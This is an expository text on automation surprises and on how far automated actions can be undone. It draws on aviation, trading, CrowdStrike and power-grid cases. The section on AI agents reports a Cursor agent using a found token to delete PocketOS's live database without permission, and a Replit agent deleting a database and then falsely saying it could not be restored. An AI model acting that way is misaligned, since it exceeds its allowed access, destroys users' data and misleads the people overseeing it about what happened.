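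The pilot's understanding matches the autopilot's state if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the altitude limit whenever the autopilot has armed that limit or is in altitude capture, and at no other time.

At the start, L, A and C are all false, so the rule holds. When the pilot arms the limit, L and A become true. When the aircraft nears the limit, A becomes false and C becomes true, and the rule still holds. When the pilot then changes the vertical speed, C becomes false too, leaving only L true, so the rule fails. Murphi found this failure in 0.24 seconds and listed the events that led to it.

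Rushby also used Murphi to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached the chosen altitude. When Rushby added this change to his model, Murphi found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot would now cancel the limit, although the pilot would expect it to remain in force. Rushby reversed that part of the repair and found another problem. A pilot who pressed the altitude button again during capture would expect to cancel the level-off, but the autopilot would level off anyway. He changed the model so that the button had no effect during capture, and Murphi then found no disagreement in any of the seven states it could reach.

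Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot, who might at any time misremember whether the limit was armed. He added a light that was on exactly when the autopilot had the limit armed. In the repaired design, a pilot who checked the light before every action never got an unexpected result.

A model checker covers every possible situation in a simplified model of the system and its user, while experiments with test pilots cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he did not model the demands on a pilot's attention. The method can therefore show that a design could mislead someone with a particular understanding of it, but not how often that will happen. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the method with simulations of how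 pilots and automation behave over time.

Researchers have used model checking on cars too. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities that could confuse drivers. They found 52 state transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping a driver informed of what the system was doing.

### What pilots understand about their autopilots

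Rushby based the pilot's diagram on plausible assumptions and did not ask pilots. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain five surprises and analysed 178 questionnaires. In one scenario, which resembled Palmer's case, controllers assigned a lower altitude just as the autopilot began to capture the old one. After the pilot entered the new altitude, the aircraft climbed without levelling off.

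Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 44 gave only acceptable explanations and 37 gave none. In the easiest scenario, which had an equivalent in manual flying, an aircraft overshot the line to the runway after a sharp turn. For that scenario, 83 per cent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21 per cent for a scenario that depended on calculations inside the flight computer, which pilots cannot see.

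Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who could explain the surprises. Pilots may learn from experience what an autopilot usually does without learning why, which would be enough until an unusual combination of events occurred. But the questionnaire measured only whether pilots could explain a surprise, and some who couldn't may still have known how to stop it.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

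On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The main source is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one unless the system had detected a fault in it. During the approach, the left altimeter read −8 feet, but the system did not register an error. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter.

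Because of the false reading, the autothrottle entered a mode called "retard flare", which normally cuts engine power just before touchdown, below 27 feet. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its path to the runway by raising the nose, which helped maintain lift as the aircraft slowed.

This was an indirect mode change, and the crew had good reason to think the loss of power was normal. Air traffic control had brought them in close to the runway at 2,000 feet, so they had to meet the descent path from above and would have needed to slow down and descend anyway. The word RETARD appeared on their displays, but their manuals did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect the autothrottle. The Board concluded that the crew could not have known the autothrottle was using the false height.

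The pilots could have seen the aircraft slowing down. At 750 feet, its speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. The crew were still working through their landing checklist, and the captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the route. A third pilot was there to point out anything they missed, but he was dealing with messages to and from the cabin crew. Nobody reacted until 460 feet, when the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall.

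The aircraft would have kept flying normally if the crew had immediately applied full power and lowered the nose. The first officer began to push the throttle levers forward, but the captain took control, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back. The captain switched it off but did not add power at once. Nine seconds after the warning started, the levers were fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

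The accident fits the going-sour pattern closely. It began with a fault that other crews had handled safely, according to a Dutch Safety Board summary (2010). The Board attributed the crash to a combination of circumstances that each occur somewhere in the world every day. Several rules could have stopped the sequence, especially the airline's requirement to abandon a landing if the aircraft was not fully prepared for it at 1,000 feet.

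In 2004 Boeing's safety board had already discussed two flights on which a false altimeter reading caused the autothrottle to enter the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have informed airlines and pilots. Boeing replied that an emergency checklist has to start from a fault that pilots can readily identify, and this one produced no alert.

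How much blame the pilots deserved remained controversial. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) cites a New York Times article saying that the Board commissioned a study from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, then left most of it out of its report after comments from Boeing and American officials. *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* recounts that the Board published the study the day after the New York Times described its findings. The official report also criticised Boeing, air traffic control and the airline's safety programme, so NL Times oversimplifies when it says the report mainly blamed the pilots. In the NZ Herald, Dekker called the crash a warning that nobody had taken seriously before the later Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

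### How often pilots are surprised

Accident reports do not show how common surprises are on ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. In under 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed, the aircraft entered an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. They estimated that each pilot had a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

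The median pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year would be about one in every 110 flights. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. The result for experience seems to conflict with the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, but experienced pilots may be better at anticipating what the automation will do even if they are no better at explaining it.

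These figures depend on memory and on who chose to answer. Official reports may be even less complete. In 2008, Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports, and none mentioned altimeter problems or the autothrottle cutting power during an approach. Crews on two flights shortly before the accident had experienced similar problems but did not report them, because the faults did not recur on the ground or on the flight home.

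A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path found that insufficient knowledge of automated systems was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents it examined. This is consistent with the Dutch survey, since a problem that is usually harmless can still be common among the few flights that end badly. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) quotes the American report as saying that training could be better but had not been able to prevent such errors completely, because the systems are complex.

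### Complacent pilots or confusing systems

Researchers disagree about whether surprises result mainly from how individual pilots use their attention or from how pilots and automation work together. The two explanations lead to different remedies.

Parasuraman and Manzey set out the individual-cognition model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which people who trust a machine too much check it less. As long as nothing goes wrong, they become more careless, until they lose track of the situation and a failure surprises them.

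In the sensemaking model, people interpret what they see through their current understanding of events. Even when they are looking hard, they may overlook signs that do not fit, until the difference between what they expect and what they observe becomes too large. Surprise is the moment they realise that their understanding is wrong and start looking for a better one.

De Boer and Dekker tested the two models with answers from the Dutch survey, in which 180 pilots described their most recent surprise.

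| Question | Individual-cognition prediction | Sensemaking prediction | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot trust the automation less afterwards? | Yes, perhaps much less | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change |
| Who or what discovered the problem? | An alert or another crew member | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves |
| What was the main cause? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

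De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favoured the sensemaking model, but each result is open to other explanations. The complacency model allows for a large loss of trust after one failure but does not require it, and about two-fifths of the pilots did report some loss. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" This wording would tend to bring to mind surprises they had noticed themselves, and pilots could not report a problem they had missed entirely.

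The third result is the most doubtful. De Boer and Dekker counted "system malfunction" as evidence that pilots misunderstood the automation, because they reasoned that aircraft systems very rarely break. But surprises are rare too, so even uncommon malfunctions could cause a large share of them. The percentages for other causes are also hard to compare. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed too much trust 38 times, which is 12 per cent of the 315 causes that pilots named but 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. Their figure for poor knowledge of aircraft systems, 19 per cent, appears to be a share of surprises. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than poor knowledge.

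The survey is therefore better evidence that pilots find automation surprises confusing than that complacency seldom causes those surprises. Pilots are also poorly placed to report their own complacency, as De Boer and Dekker partly acknowledge when they discuss the limits of self-reporting. The experiments on complacency measured what people missed, but they used simulations much simpler than an airline cockpit.

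Flight 1951 partly fits both explanations. The crew had not watched their speed closely, which the individual-cognition model would predict. But the reduced power matched what they expected from a steep approach, and the sensemaking model better explains why three pilots missed the same signs. Woods and Sarter reject the choice between human error and excessive automation, and treat such accidents as failures of coordination between people and automation.

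#### Training and display design

If complacency is the main problem, airlines should train pilots to keep checking reliable equipment and give them alerts that work even when they are not watching the instruments. After the Schiphol crash, the Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and regulators assess an audible warning of low speed. Such a warning would also help under the sensemaking model, because it would reveal the mismatch sooner.

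Telling pilots to pay closer attention will achieve less if the main problem is that they cannot make sense of the automation. According to an extract posted on a pilots' forum by alf5071h, Dekker's study criticised the manufacturer's advice after the crash, which in effect told crews to "stare harder" at the machine. He objected that this left in place a design in which a single failure could cause an accident. Supporters of the sensemaking model would instead have crews practise with ambiguous and conflicting information, and would consider redesigning automation so that pilots can understand it accurately.

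Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do on reaching or missing that target. With this training, the crew of flight 1951 would have learned that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. Knowing this would have given them a reason to connect the −8 on the captain's display with the word RETARD, though they would still have had to do so during a busy approach.

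## When an automated action cannot be undone in time

The crew of flight 1951 had only seconds to save their aircraft once the stall warning sounded. Most automated actions leave people more time to correct a mistake. A bank that charges a customer twice can refund the money weeks later, and a writer who deletes the wrong paragraph can usually restore it with a keystroke. People have to catch a machine's mistake sooner when they can do less about it afterwards.

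### Degrees of reversibility

Two recent papers on AI agents grade actions by how far someone can undo them. AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or another company's service. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes that resemble older ones from database research. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five.

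| What people can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing, for example after reading a file | Idempotent | No effect |
| Restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | Restorable |
| Offset the effect with a further action, at an acceptable cost | Compensable | Compensable |
| Recover only with another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | Hard to recover |
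| Neither recall the effect nor offset it | Irreversible | Irreversible |

Rollback restores a system to an earlier recorded state. Compensation offsets an earlier action with a new one, such as a refund. After a refund, the customer has still gone without the money for a while, and the bank's records show two payments instead of none.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent who acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first requirement but not the other two.

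#### A file, an email, a bank transfer and a missile

Deleting a file can belong to several of these classes, even though the command is the same each time. If the person who deleted the file has a complete copy and no outsider has noticed the change, they can restore it exactly. If only the IT department can reach the copy, the file is harder to recover. If there is no copy and nobody can recreate the contents, the deletion is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences when they closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

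The two papers disagree about a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's medical records to a stranger. The stricter rule is safer for software that cannot tell these emails apart, although it treats many harmless messages as serious.

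Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. That seems too strong for an ordinary bank transfer, because an honest recipient can send the money back. By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the transfer would count as hard to recover, since the sender depends on the recipient, a bank or a court. Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik similarly warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are more difficult to undo. The transfer's class can also change over time. The sender may be able to cancel it before it settles, but may have no one to recover the money from once a fraudster has withdrawn it.

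Neither paper discusses weapons, but a missile strike that kills people is irreversible under both sets of definitions. If the designers provided a way to divert or destroy the missile in flight, the crew has at most until impact to use it. A government can pay the victims' families, which lawyers would call compensation, but the payment does not offset a death the way a refund offsets a charge.

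#### What the classes leave out

These classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Sending an email with a spelling mistake is irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's rule but hardly matters, and a compensable action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

Actions are also hard to classify in advance. In draft ratings of 536 tools that agents can use, Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. The review matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools and put 67 of the others in a more serious class. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the effect.

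Zhai and colleagues score a task by the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have exactly reversible effects. If nine of an agent's ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.9, and they infer that in 100 steps the agent will take, on average, at least 10 that nobody can undo without some loss. This assumes that the agent uses the tenth tool at least as often as the average tool, but an agent that never uses it will take no such steps. The ratio also does not measure how much damage an action does, so it would still be 0.9 if a single use of the tenth tool could delete the only copy of a database.

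The broader argument is more convincing. Once an agent has sent an email or settled a payment, better planning cannot undo it, so making agents more capable does not remove the problem. People have to change the tools instead, for example by adding a way to cancel.

### The recovery condition

To undo a harmful action, people must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. If W is the recovery window, they succeed only if:

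time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < W

Suppose a bank's software starts sending payments to the wrong accounts at noon, and the payments become final at five o'clock, so W is five hours. A clerk notices at two. Engineers find the cause by half past three, and a director approves a recall an hour later. The recall takes 45 minutes. Nobody has been especially slow, but the whole response takes five and a quarter hours, and the payments are final before the recall is finished.

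The bank could have saved them by suspending all payments at two o'clock, because the clerk could have done that without knowing the cause. Stopping the system removes the need to diagnose the problem before acting. This is possible only if the system has a safe state, and a false alarm would needlessly delay every legitimate payment.

Harm often builds up gradually, with no single deadline for stopping it. If it grows at a rate r and the most an organisation can tolerate is L, the time available to stop it is W = L/r, so doubling the rate halves the time. A clerk who issues ten refunds an hour and has misread the rules will make five mistakes before a colleague notices half an hour later. Software with the same error that issues ten refunds a second will make 18,000 in that half hour.

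Automation shortens the window in this way but does little to speed up people's response. Even a trained cockpit crew can take minutes to respond, as in the simulator study of incapacitated captains, and an organisation also has to find the right employee and get approval. An automatic alarm can cut the time to detect a fault almost to nothing, but if people still have to interpret the alarm and agree on a response, the other three terms stay roughly the same. In tightly coupled systems, the window may be shorter than any one of those three.

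### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. These facts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was meant to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that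 counted the shares and had not tested Power Peg again.

The router ran on eight servers. A technician missed one of them when installing the new code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

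The average loss was about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is a rough measure of the cost of delay, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed these positions. Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second.

#### How Knight spent the 45 minutes

Knight could have detected the fault before it did any harm. The market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

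Even without the emails, senior staff noticed soon after the market opened that an unusually large position was building up in one account. Finding the cause took much longer, partly because the account collected trades from several sources and nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from. The monitoring software also issued no automatic alerts, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

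The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had all been in this account and had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second, too quickly for a person to notice and step in.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding what to do. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it. If they had done so after five minutes, and losses had built up at the average rate, Knight would have lost about $51 million, a ninth of the actual figure.

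They made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too.

Rollback is a sensible first response to trouble after an update, but Knight restored the old code while orders were still arriving with the flag set. That code had been harmless for years because no such orders had reached it. The time Knight's staff spent on diagnosis was therefore useful in principle, since repairing a system while it keeps running requires knowing what is wrong with it. They could have left the diagnosis until later only if they had stopped the router first.

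The SEC concluded that, without suitable controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Speed was not the only cause, since a second technician could have found the missed server in the days before the market opened. But it explains why an ordinary software installation mistake cost so much once trading had started.

### The CrowdStrike update

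Knight's staff did not know what to undo. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike identified a faulty update fairly quickly and withdrew it, but many of the affected computers could not receive the correction.

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released a Falcon update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update made them crash, restart and crash again. Machines that came online after 05:27 were safe because CrowdStrike had replaced the faulty file by then. The company as a whole took 78 minutes to complete the four steps from detection to action.

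This did not help computers that had already downloaded the file and could not stay running long enough to download its replacement. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* first advised restarting the computer so that it could try again to download the corrected file. The company strongly recommended using a network cable, because a computer connects to the internet much faster by cable than over Wi-Fi. The restart worked only if the computer downloaded the file before it crashed again. Otherwise, someone had to start the computer in a special repair mode and delete the faulty file.

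CrowdStrike sent out the faulty update in one release and issued a correction 78 minutes later, but the manual repair had to be done one computer at a time. At ten minutes each, 8.5 million such repairs would take about 1.4 million hours of work. The real figure was lower because some machines recovered after a restart and some others could be repaired with automated methods. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that customers and the company's own teams brought many systems back within hours, and that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the correction.

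### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

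The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

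Railway stored its regular volume backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars.

#### How much PocketOS recovered

Accounts conflict on the outcome. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Crane had said much the same in his first post, but that was before Railway found another copy.

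Both companies later said the data had been recovered. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery. In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of getting involved.

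Crane's confirmation is better evidence than Railway's own, because he had publicly attacked the company and mentioned lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. Only Railway explicitly says that all the data was restored, and there is no independent check of every record. But no first-hand evidence supports the claim that the loss was permanent.

#### Nine seconds and thirty hours

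Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a fire or hardware failure. But the deletion also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, according to Abdelwahab. PocketOS did not know that an intact copy still existed.

Crane says he alerted Railway publicly within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Once Cooper took charge, the restoration took half an hour, less than 2 per cent of the delay. The rest was spent reaching someone who both knew about the other copy and had the power to use it. Crane's first post also quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the alert, so it is unclear why this took so long.

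The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which removed it immediately with no option to undo. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, a customer could restore the data after a dashboard deletion but depended on Railway's staff after a deletion through the interface. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the interface.

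### Replit

An automated system can also tell its operator that an action cannot be undone when it can. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was using Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a database without his permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

This was false. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated", or made up, its answer, and that stored checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it searched the company's documentation before answering such questions. The account of the recovery comes from Replit, which had an interest in reporting a good outcome, but customers can verify whether checkpoints exist more easily than they can verify most claims.

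PocketOS struggled to find someone who could restore its data, while Lemkin got a wrong diagnosis from the tool that had caused the problem. A wrong diagnosis like this can use up the time available for recovery, because people who believe their data is gone stop looking for it. They may start to rebuild it by hand, or overwrite the copy they could have restored.

The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when Crane asked it to explain itself. It called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", although Railway later reversed the deletion. A language model can produce a fluent account of what it did without having any information about backups held elsewhere. Finding out whether a deletion is reversible requires asking the people who run the storage or trying to restore the data.

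### How an undo fails

In the simplest case, an automated action cannot be undone because nobody saved the earlier state. A copy has to be made before the action, and ordinary undo commands do not always provide one. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that edits databases and found that it made each change permanent before reporting that it had finished, so the standard command for cancelling a change could no longer cancel it. They could restore the old values only because they had copied them beforehand.

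A copy gives little protection if it is stored beside the original. PocketOS's regular backups would have helped if someone had entered the wrong data, but not if someone had deleted the volume. The disaster backups survived because they were stored elsewhere.

The person who needs the copy may also lack the authority to use it. The agent's token let it destroy PocketOS's data, but Crane did not have the access needed to restore the offsite copy. When companies grant permissions, they tend to consider what a person or program may change, and can easily overlook whether the same person can undo the change.

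Sometimes a fix exists but cannot reach the systems that need it. CrowdStrike's replacement file had to travel over the internet to computers that could not stay online. Any repair that depends on the system it is meant to fix has this weakness. An engineer who cuts off a distant network by mistake, for example, cannot use that network to reconnect it.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that compared and merged the versions kept the later work, but left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. In another test, with the version-control program Git, an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved one on top of it. The usual command for undoing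 the latest change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on artificial files, so they do not show how often such losses happen in practice, but they do show that even a perfect backup becomes less useful as people keep working.

Finally, an automated action can have effects outside the system that people can restore. Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but that did not give those investors the prices they would otherwise have had. Railway recovered PocketOS's bookings on Sunday, after customers had arrived on Saturday at rental firms that did not know who they were.

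## When the delegation itself cannot be taken back

People can recover from a machine's mistake and still be unable to do without the machine. A bank may refund every customer whose money its fraud software failed to protect, yet have nobody who could check the next day's payments by hand. Conversely, a bank that installed the software last week could have clerks check payments again tomorrow, even if it can never recover some of the money it has already sent.

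A delegation becomes irreversible in an institutional sense when taking the task back would cost more than the organisation can afford or take longer than it can wait. Managers can reach this point without deciding to, by making a series of savings that each seem reasonable.

### Four obstacles to taking a task back

The simplest obstacle is that the organisation has got rid of its fallback. A bank that had let its clerks go would have to recruit and train new ones while payments kept arriving. Its former clerks would be out of practice even if they agreed to come back.

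Other systems may also have come to depend on the automation. Suppose shops now expect the bank to approve a payment within two seconds, and an insurer sets its prices using the software's risk scores. Even if the bank rehired every clerk, going back would disrupt the shops and the insurer. Social scientists call this lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes it less to technical superiority than to coordination, money already spent, organisational routines and sometimes small accidents of history. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and one later became standard. A company that then switched to a different gauge, even a better one, would have cut its trains off from everyone else's track.

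Automation can also increase the work beyond what people could do. If the bank once had 300 clerks who each checked 200 payments a day, they checked 60,000 in total. Software makes checking so cheap that the bank now checks all 2 million of its daily payments. Even with their skills intact, the original clerks could handle only 3 per cent of them, and the bank would need 10,000 clerks to check them all. It could return to manual checking only by checking fewer payments, for example just the largest. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) suggests that human oversight of AI may fail for the same reason, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings, which would add a second delegation to the first.

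Finally, competition may make withdrawal too expensive. Even a bank that had kept enough clerks would lose customers if its rivals approved payments faster and more cheaply. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight of AI to be at a similar disadvantage, perhaps until they can no longer compete. A regulator could remove the disadvantage by requiring every bank to use clerks, but banks without enough trained clerks would need time to train them.

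### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people tend to discover such obstacles too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do, it has become hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and for control. Many effects appear only after people use a technology widely and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to remove.

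The bank could try its software on 1 per cent of payments and learn how often it makes mistakes. It would learn much less about how criminals will adapt once every bank uses similar software. The banks can find that out only by adopting the software, and by then they may have dismissed their clerks.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. He also wanted them to keep several options open. This part of his work gets less attention than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more than they engage with his work in depth.

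Kolt and colleagues address the same problem in AI by calling for governments that can act early. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information and may achieve little afterwards. But a government that acts on poor information may block something useful. An organisation that keeps a fallback needs less foresight, because it can adopt the technology and change its mind later.

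### What a fallback is worth

A choice that people can still reverse has extra value if they will learn more later. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for someone who does not mind taking risks. People miss it if they compare their options as though they had to settle everything today. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached this result in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) by considering whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

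In an invented example, a company automates a task for two years and saves 10 a year, or 7 if it also pays to keep its old method as a fallback. The automation has a 0.2 probability of containing a flaw that becomes apparent only at the start of year two. If the company continues with the flawed automation, it loses 30 that year instead of saving 10. If it returns to the old method, it breaks even that year.

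| Policy | Year one | Year two if sound (0.8) | Year two if flawed (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the fallback at once | 10 | 10 | −30 | 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 |
| Keep it for a year, then dismantle it or revert | 7 | 10 | 0 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15 |
| Keep it and never use it | 7 | 7 | −33 | 7 + 5.6 − 6.6 = 6 |

Keeping the fallback for a year costs 3 and avoids an expected loss of 6 (0.2 × 30), so the company gains an expected 3 by waiting. If the probability of a flaw were below 0.1, keeping the fallback would cost more than the expected loss it avoided.

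The worst policy is to pay for a fallback and never use it. In the flawed case, the company loses 30 from the automation and another 3 on idle people and equipment. If the company had only an even chance of reverting when the flaw appeared, and otherwise carried on and lost 30, its expected total would fall from 15 to 12, the same as if it had dismantled the fallback at once. A fallback is therefore worth paying for only if someone would use it. Managers who championed the automation may be unwilling to revert, especially if the first signs of trouble are ambiguous.

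The example favors keeping a fallback because the flaw appears so early. If it appeared only in year four, the company would have to spend 9 on its fallback beforehand to avoid the same expected loss of 6. A company could therefore rationally give up its fallback before a rare or slow-developing fault appeared. This calculation is less reassuring if a fault could kill people or destroy the company rather than spoil a single year.

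### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, the companies were attractive targets because their automation let someone open breakers at many substations remotely. The attackers also wiped computers and ruined communications equipment, so that the companies could not use the same remote controls to restore power.

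The companies could still send field staff to the substations, who switched them from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours.

Normal operation took much longer to return. According to a February 2016 alert on the website of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, all three companies were still running under constraints two months after the attack. The fallback restored customers' electricity, but staff had to run the grid without the automated dispatch centre that had made this easier and safer. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems in this way. The Ukrainian outage was also fairly small, so the response does not show that staff could restart a whole country's grid by hand.

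### Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to rely on its fallback for weeks after a ransomware attack that affected 32,000 employees in 40 countries. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. When the company discovered the attack on 19 March 2019, it shut down its networks and servers. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, while others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

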